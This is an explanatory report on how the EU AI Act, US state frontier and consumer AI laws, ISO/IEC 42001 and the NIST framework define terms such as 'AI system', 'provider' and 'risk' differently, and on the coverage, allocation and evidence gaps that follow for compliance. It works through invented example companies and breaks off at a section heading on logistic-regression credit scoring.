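# How differing definitions in AI standards and AI laws create compliance gaps

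## What are these standards and laws, and why do their definitions matter?

Companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) face two kinds of rules. A statute is a binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, and regulators can penalise a company that breaks it. A standard is a document agreed in a standards body, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. AI statutes and standards share many terms, including "AI system", "provider", "deployer" and "risk", but often define them differently. This can create compliance gaps, where a company satisfies one document but not another, or finds that a law it expected to obey does not apply to it.

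### The documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines AI terms but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, uses those terms and sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, typically for three years with a yearly surveillance audit. Certification covers how the organisation works, not whether a particular product is fit to sell.

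The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance and does not lead to certification, but according to Dhiman, US agencies increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI with more than two hundred suggested actions.

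The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) distinguishes its two main parts by their triggers, which are risk for AI systems and capability for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A GPAI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. For AI systems, the Act bans a few practices, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses, adds transparency duties for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. Companies can follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, to show that they meet the requirements those standards cover.

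The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but several states have passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three of these states, California, New York and Illinois, which all regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect. That law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections.

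New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). So does the Illinois law, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Colorado regulates decisions about consumers instead of frontier models. Its governor signed a replacement for the state's earlier AI act on 14 May 2026. The old act covered "high-risk" AI systems, and the new one covers "automated decision making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the developer xAI delays it. Outside the EU and the US, Japan passed a national AI law in 2025 and South Korea's took effect in January 2026.

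The three frontier laws address overlap only with future federal rules. A state agency may recognise a federal requirement that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer may then follow it instead of the state requirement. In California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster describes no similar option for developers that comply with the AI Act or hold an ISO certificate.

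### Models, systems and training compute

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a product or service that contains one or more models, along with other parts such as an interface, filters and connections to other software. One model can be part of thousands of systems, made by companies that have no contact with its developer. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. SB 53 concerns models, but its definition of an AI model blurs the distinction by beginning with "an engineered or machine-based system". ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations.

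Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators use it as a rough proxy for capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested what the model can do. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. The AI Act's comparable threshold is 10^25, and providers of GPAI models above it normally have extra duties. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers compute an excellent first filter for deciding which models a law should cover, and recommends combining it with other tools, particularly capability evaluations.

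### Three companies and a series of tests

Three invented companies serve as an example. Developer A, based in California with annual revenue above $500 million, sells access to a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP. It also has a stronger model, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, which it keeps for its own use. Company B fine-tunes A's released model (trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) and uses it to build a tool that screens job applicants. Employer C uses the tool to hire people. A and B sell in the EU, and C hires there.

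A legal duty binds a company only if the facts fit every relevant definition. The thing in question must be of a kind the law regulates and must be above the threshold, if there is one. The company must also be the kind of actor that owes the duty and must be doing the regulated activity.

For example, under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

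| Test for the transparency report | A's released model | A's in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Object: is it a foundation model (broad training data, general output, many tasks)? | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold: did training take more than 10^26 operations? | No | Yes |
| Actor: has A trained a frontier model? | Yes, the in-house one | Yes |
| Activity: has A made it available to third parties? | Yes | No |
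| Is a report due? | No | No |

A does not have to report on either model, because the one the public can use is too small and the other, though large enough, has no outside users.

The law still applies to A, because the transparency report is only one of several duties and each has its own tests. A has trained a frontier model and its revenue exceeds $500 million, so it is a "large frontier developer". It must publish a safety framework that applies to its frontier models, including their internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The in-house model meets all the tests for both duties.

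The released model could also exceed the threshold later without A training a new one. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, so the model would exceed the threshold if A used more than another 4×10^25 operations to improve it.

The EU treats the same released model differently. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place GPAI models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A's model does not have to reach a 10^26 threshold to be covered there. B's tool is regulated separately and carries its own duties, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk uses.

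### When the AI Act applies

The date is another test, and it is easy to overlook. EU lawyers distinguish between a law's "entry into force" and its "application". Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that entry into force often only begins a transition period, and that regulators can enforce a rule once it is "applicable". The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates of some stages.

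The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The European Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 8 July, the date it carries. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Some secondary sources give earlier dates. The European Parliament Research Service says the EU adopted it on 29 May 2026, which may be a slip for 29 June, and Dhiman refers to amendments of May 2026, the month in which negotiators reached their agreement.

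The legislators gave their reasons in the second recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that would oversee them were both late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
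|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for the rules already applicable, including those on GPAI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 to meet the transparency rule on synthetic content |
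| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

For B and C, the important row is 2 December 2027. Before the Omnibus, the rules for recruitment tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the two companies gained sixteen months, and possibly more. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 111(2), which brings older high-risk systems under the Act only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. If B starts selling its tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the high-risk rules will not apply to it. (Systems intended for public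 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.) Few AI products seem likely to stay unchanged long enough to benefit for years, but a company that compared only the definitions in two texts would miss the exception.

### Three kinds of gap

Differences in definition cause trouble in three distinct ways, and the remedies differ.

A coverage gap exists where an actor, model or activity falls outside every text's definitions. Suppose a Californian start-up trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and uses it only internally, for work that never leaves the state. The model is below SB 53's compute threshold, and nobody has placed it on the EU market. The start-up could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act imposes any obligations on it for this model.

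An allocation gap exists where a duty falls on a party that cannot perform it, or on nobody. B, as the maker of a high-risk tool, may need to know how A trained and tested the underlying model, and only A has that information. If A did not have to share it, B could have a duty it cannot perform. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, as the Omnibus rewrote it, therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Here, a gap exists only if that agreement is missing or inadequate.

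An evidence gap exists when proof of compliance with one text does not count as proof of compliance with another. If B holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has found that B's management system conforms to the standard. The certificate does not establish that the screening tool is accurate enough or that a person can properly oversee it, both of which the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Dhiman lists this gap among the points where attempts to merge the three main documents fail. His paper is conceptual and has no field test, but this point does not need one because it follows from what each document covers.

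Not every difference between definitions is a gap, because legislators leave some things out on purpose. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The limit that excludes A's released model from SB 53 is therefore a deliberate policy choice, not a drafting error.

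The Omnibus offers a contrasting case, in which changing the definition was the right fix. The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because they are a "safety component" of a product, but its original definition of that phrase was unclear. In the Omnibus's seventh recital, Parliament and the Council acknowledged that this risked extending the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". They narrowed the definition so that a system used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

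Many differences between texts have no such record behind them. In those cases, a difference in definitions is not enough to establish a gap. One would also want to identify a company, model or use that has lost a protection legislators meant to provide.

A deliberately chosen threshold can also become unsuitable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (attacks that turn a model against its user or bypass its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also bring more dangerous models below the threshold. The California Legislature allowed for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to write a yearly report, starting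 in 2027, to help determine whether the thresholds need to change.

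## How does a voluntary standard come to count in law?

EU law has a set procedure for accepting standards as evidence of compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 has not completed it, so Company B's certificate is of little use to the company under the AI Act. US states have no equivalent procedure, but some of their laws offer a defence to companies that follow recognised standards, and California makes large frontier developers describe how they use such standards. The EU and state approaches also differ in whose definitions apply when a law and a standard use the same word differently.

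### The European procedure

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act does the same. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards.

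The procedure starts with a formal request from the European Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, which was still a proposal. It replaced that request in June 2025 because the Act's final text had changed and the work was badly delayed. The new request, M/613 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025), covers only high-risk AI systems and lists ten subjects.

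| Subject of the requested standard | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 |
| Information for deployers | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (three subjects) | 15 |
| Quality management system | 17 |
| Conformity assessment (checking that a system complies) | 43 |

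The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed the deadline. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

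A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come mostly through national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, explain the Act to the experts and point out problems, but they have no vote and do not write the text. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC members then vote on the final version.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate this work. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. That figure comes from a questionnaire run by one of the committee's own task groups, and the Commission has no official statistics to check it against. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November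 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but two days later it called for more openness from the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), a system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

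The presumption makes compliance easier to prove, but it does not protect a provider from every challenge. Article 79 of the Act covers cases where a system falls short because the harmonised standard itself was flawed. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a published standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to it. Providers do not have to use the standard if they can show compliance another way.

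Parts of this procedure may change because Article 40 relies on a 2012 regulation on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed to replace. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### Whose definitions apply

M/613 gives priority to the Act's definitions. CEN and CENELEC may base a harmonised standard wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The Commission specifies that this includes consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations.

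A harmonised standard may not contradict any definition in the Act. If the Act leaves a term undefined, the standard may not define it in a way that goes against what the legislators intended. A standard's definition may differ from the Act's without contradicting it, but the standard must then note the difference in its foreword and in an annex, and state that the Act's definition prevails.

The Commission also defined two words in the request itself. "Risk" has the Act's meaning, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. "Accuracy", which the Act does not define, means the system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The Commission warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of it.

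These rules leave room for judgement because it is not always clear whether a definition merely differs from the legal one or contradicts it. JTC 21 decides first, and the Commission reviews its decision. In principle the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, since it treats harmonised standards as part of EU law once the Official Journal has published their references.

The Commission has considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and judged the standard unsuitable. It gave two reasons, which it called foundational: "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems have different objectives.

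The second reason is a difference in purpose, which would remain even if the two texts defined every word identically. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives, which it has much freedom to choose. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to ensure that the provider's products comply with the Act.

B can still use much of its work on the ISO standard in Europe. Much of what is required (assigning responsibilities, keeping records, auditing) is the same, and the European standard that JTC 21 wrote instead has an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. But B's ISO certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity.

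### The first harmonised standard, EN 18286

The European standard, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and was the first standard written to support the AI Act. JTC 21 sent a draft out for public enquiry in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. The Official Journal published the reference on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

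Following the standard brought no presumption of conformity before that date. The British Standards Institution's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced on 24 July that the standard was available, so for almost three months a company could follow it fully and have no more legal protection than one that followed ISO/IEC 42001.

In its October 2025 draft, previewed in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), JTC 21 took general management terms such as "audit", "competence" and "corrective action" from the wording that ISO and IEC share across their management standards, sometimes with small changes, and put terms relating to the AI Act in a separate list. It explained "quality" as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning and ties the whole system to the law.

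The final version of EN 18286 covers organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN added a sentence saying that it is primarily for those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. Developer A therefore cannot use the standard to show that it meets its duties as the provider of a GPAI model, though it could use it for a recruitment tool if it built one itself. The draft lacked the added sentence, and readers might have expected the standard to help with both models and systems, because the AI Act uses "provider" for companies that develop either.

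#### What the standard covers

M/613 requires each harmonised standard to include an annex showing which parts of the Act the standard covers and which it does not. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, and the presumption applies only to the parts listed there as covered. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17. A compliance vendor's summary of the annex gives the coverage as Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). This fits M/613, which has no separate standard for the technical documentation in Article 11 and requires CEN and CENELEC to cover it elsewhere, particularly in the quality management standard.

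Article 17(1) lists what a provider's quality management system must include, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for testing and data management, and a process for reporting serious incidents. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. If the vendor's summary is right, the presumption does not cover what the documentation must contain, which Article 11 addresses after that sentence.

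The larger omission is the requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 has a clause on data management, for instance, but a provider with a good procedure for managing data may still have trained its system on unsuitable data. Article 10 sets the requirements for the data, and M/613 assigns those to a different standard. The same applies to human oversight, accuracy and the other subjects in the table above. B can therefore use EN 18286 to prove that its quality management system is adequate, but not to prove that its recruitment tool meets the requirements for AI systems.

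Article 40 gives the presumption for the requirements in "Section 2" of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which consists of Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, on quality management systems, is in Section 3. On a literal reading, a harmonised standard therefore creates a presumption for technical documentation but not for the quality management system, which is the main subject of EN 18286. M/613 does not resolve this, since its recital on the presumption mentions only Articles 9 to 15 while the request as a whole also covers Article 17. The Commission evidently takes the broader view, as it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 to see whether it could give a presumption for Article 17. A regulator seems unlikely to reject a standard that the Commission requested, checked and published, but an opponent could still argue from the wording that the presumption does not cover Article 17.

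None of this is urgent for B, which has about a year to adopt EN 18286 before its duties under Article 17 start, though the other standards may not arrive in that time. BSI is also planning an overview of how the harmonised standards fit together, including their key terms, but says it will contain no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

### General-purpose models: a code instead of a standard

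Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for GPAI models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the existing code of practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. GPAI providers' duties already apply, so developers such as A may go several years without a standard that gives them a presumption of conformity.

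Providers of general-purpose AI models have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers, civil society and others, and the European Commission endorsed it. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most capable models, safety and security. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes and harmonised standards as similar because both are practical tools that help companies comply, but the two differ in legal weight.

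Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Under these articles, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Signing the Code is therefore a recognised way for A to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still decides whether A complies. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission may also consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

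In practice, signing the Code may differ less from following a harmonised standard than it seems. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories are keeping to the Code, so they have a fairly clear idea of what it will check. The difference would matter most in a dispute, where a provider that had followed a harmonised standard could rely on a presumption created by the law itself, while a signatory would depend on the Commission still considering the Code adequate.

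The Act's definitions also apply here. The Code's safety and security chapter uses the Act's meaning for any term defined in Article 3 and adds definitions only for other terms. Signing the Code cannot change whether A is a provider or whether its model is a GPAI model.

### Defences in Colorado and Texas

In the United States, standards have entered state AI laws mainly through defences. Legislators name a document such as the NIST framework in the statute, and a company accused of breaking the law can defend itself by showing that it followed that document. Unlike in Europe, where the Commission does this, no public authority first checks whether the document's definitions match the statute's.

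Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, used standards in two ways. It required deployers of high-risk systems to have a risk management programme, and made the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 reference points for whether the programme was reasonable. It also created an affirmative defence, which the accused company had to prove. The company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with the NIST and ISO documents, another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to them, or a framework designated by the state's attorney general.

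B's ISO certificate would have counted for more under the Colorado act than it does in the EU, because the legislature had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 by name. But no company ever used the defence, because the legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 and replaced the act before then.

The defence would have involved two sets of definitions. The statute's terms determined whether a company was covered and whether it had committed a violation, mostly by failing to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". ISO's terms determined whether it had complied with ISO/IEC 42001. A company could in theory have had a sound ISO management system that did too little to address the kind of discrimination the statute covered. Because the company also had to cure the violation, following the standard was not enough by itself, which limited the harm from such a mismatch. In one place the act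 adopted definitions from a standards body, NIST, for "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

Texas has a similar defence in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits people from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to cause certain harms, including self-harm and unlawful discrimination. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation itself in one of several ways, including an internal review. The review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

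The NIST profile therefore plays a limited part in the Texas defence. Following it does not excuse a violation that someone else discovers, and a company that finds the problem through red teaming does not need to have followed it, because red teaming is a separate ground in the act.

Another problem is that the profile is about generative AI, while the act covers AI systems in general. A company that sells a conventional credit-scoring model would find much of the profile irrelevant and would probably have to rely on "another" recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 seems a strong candidate, although the act does not name it. Companies can also be certified to it, whereas it is hard to say how many of the NIST profile's suggested actions a company must take to comply "substantially".

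As in Colorado, the Texas statute's definitions determine whether a company has violated it, and the framework's terms matter only to the defence. The act has no rule for conflicts between the statute's definitions and the framework's. A court would presumably begin with the statute, because a company needs the defence only after the attorney general has alleged that it broke the law.

### California's duty to describe

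California's SB 53 only requires a large frontier developer to describe, in its published safety framework, how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The act does not list the standards that count, and it gives developers that follow them neither a presumption of compliance nor a defence.

The duty could be quite easy to meet, since a developer that used few standards could accurately say so. But other parts of SB 53 require the developer to comply with its own framework and forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding when a developer commits to it in its framework.

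The result depends heavily on how the developer words its commitment. If A writes that it "takes ISO/IEC 42001 into account", a regulator would struggle to prove that it had not. If A instead writes that it maintains a certified ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering all its frontier models, the attorney general can check that promise, and losing the certificate could put A in breach of SB 53.

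The statute's definitions, including those of "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", determine what the framework has to cover, while the standard's definitions determine only what A has promised by citing it. For example, A might have a genuine certificate that covers its public products but not its in-house model. A's framework still has to cover that model, whatever scope A agreed with its ISO auditor.

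## Do the texts mean the same thing by "AI system"?

For most products, the texts mean the same thing by "AI system". ISO/IEC 22989, the NIST framework, the AI Act and several US state laws took much of their wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and an ordinary chatbot meets all their definitions. They differ over simple software, because only some require a system to "infer". They also differ over AI models on their own, because California defines a model in words that other texts use for a system.

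### Where the definitions came from

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the definitions to the OECD's work. The OECD's expert group had in turn relied on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes an intelligent agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. That is probably why definitions that cover credit-scoring software mention "environments".

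In 2022, ISO and IEC published their own definition of an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for human-defined objectives. NIST combined the two definitions in 2023 and cited both.

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while EU legislators were finishing the AI Act. The new version requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and allows objectives to be implicit. The two texts influenced each other, according to Sun and colleagues. The OECD wanted wording that would help align definitions in the EU and elsewhere, and the final Act's definition moved closer to the OECD's.

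The European Commission's 2021 proposal had instead listed the techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical methods, and critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, recounts how the Council replaced the list with explanatory recitals that named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The final Act does not mention logistic regression.

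Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas act share a shortened version of the OECD's 2023 definition. The definition in California's SB 53 opens with NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based system" and continues much like the OECD's 2023 text.

| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Must it infer? | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | Effect on an environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | Machine-based | Human-defined | No | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Influences it |
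| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Engineered | Human-defined | No | In a note, as "automation" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST (2023) | Engineered or machine-based | "Given" | No | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Influences it |
| OECD (2023) | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Varies | Varies | Can influence it |
| AI Act (2024) | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Varying levels | Optional | Can influence it |
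| Colorado (2024, since replaced) and Texas (2025) | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Can influence it |
| California SB 53 (2025), for "artificial intelligence model" | Engineered or machine-based | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Varies | Not mentioned | Can influence it |

ISO and IEC are still revising their terminology. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 22989, uses a corrected version dated December 2025. The public enquiry on a draft amendment about generative AI ended in November 2025, according to SIST's *Informacijska tehnologija* (2025). Work on another amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*, a German project page. A company that cites the standard in a contract or a safety framework should therefore specify the version.

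The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the NIST framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these appears in the framework's definition of an AI system, so the revision need not change it.

### Differences that are only verbal

Most of the differences in the table have little legal effect, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) help to show. The Commission reads "machine-based" to include hardware, software and even biological computers, so it is hard to think of an engineered AI system that would fail the test. Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive, meaning able to learn after deployment, so lacking that ability does not exclude a system.

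The Commission considers a system autonomous if it produces an output that no person has controlled or exactly specified, so even a program that needs someone to type in all its data can qualify. Texas's definition leaves out autonomy, but is unlikely to cover many more systems as a result. Requiring a system to affect an environment is also unlikely to exclude many, because the Commission counts digital spaces and data flows as environments.

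The wording on objectives could matter a little more. The Commission explains that implicit objectives may come from training data, whereas ISO's definition mentions only objectives that humans define. ISO's definition arguably misses a system that picks up its own goals in training, although people will almost always have set some objective for it too. Either way, a harmonised standard cannot use ISO's definition to narrow the Act.

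The requirement to infer is different, because it can decide whether a company has any duties at all.

### What the Commission counts as inference

Article 3(1) of the AI Act does not explain "infers". Recital 12 says that it covers both the process of obtaining outputs and the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. It lists machine learning and approaches that reason from encoded knowledge as techniques that enable inference. The European Commission's example of the latter is early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors supplied.

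The guidelines then set out four types of system that may fall outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a learned approximation inside a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with predefined rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

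The Commission's general reason is that such systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It adds that long-established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. It excludes simple prediction systems because of their level of performance.

Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the Commission's examples. For instance, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a traditional chess program, which works by searching through possible moves.

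The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, attacked the reasons in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that how long people have used a method should be irrelevant. This seems right, since Article 3(1) mentions neither age nor performance, and being denied a loan has the same effect whether the method used is old or new.

These criticisms have not changed the text. The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July, with the passages ICCL had quoted still in place. The 2026 Omnibus amended other definitions in Article 3 but not this one, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) again referred readers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system".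 Those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### Four test cases

Four examples show where the definitions lead to different results. The first is a lender's rule engine that rejects applicants below a set income or with more than one recent missed payment. A programmer wrote every rule. The second is a logistic regression model that another lender uses to score applicants. The third is an AI agent that plans a task and calls other software to carry it out. The fourth is a file containing the weights (trained parameters) of a large language model, with no software to run it.

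The answers in the table follow the wording of each definition and, for the AI Act, the recitals and guidelines too.

| Text | Rule engine | Logistic regression | Agent | Bare weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OECD (2023) | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No |
| AI Act | No | Disputed | Yes | No, but may be a GPAI model |
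| Colorado (2024) and Texas | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| California SB 53 ("artificial intelligence model") | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Unclear from the definition alone |

The rule engine meets the three older definitions because it is a machine that makes decisions for a human-defined purpose. The AI Act does not cover it, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". The line between such a program and an expert system is not obvious, since people supply the knowledge in both. A system can be AI under the Act without a trained model, since Article 10(6) has special rules on testing data for high-risk systems of that kind.

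A lender that follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework might manage its rule engine as an AI system when the Act does not require it to, which does no harm. Leaving out a system that a law covers is more serious. A lender that used the Commission's exclusions to draw up its list of AI systems and then relied on that list in Texas could omit systems that the Texas act covers, because the Texas definition has no such exclusions. The omission alone would not be a violation, however, because the Texas prohibitions concern intentional harm.

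#### Credit scoring by logistic regression

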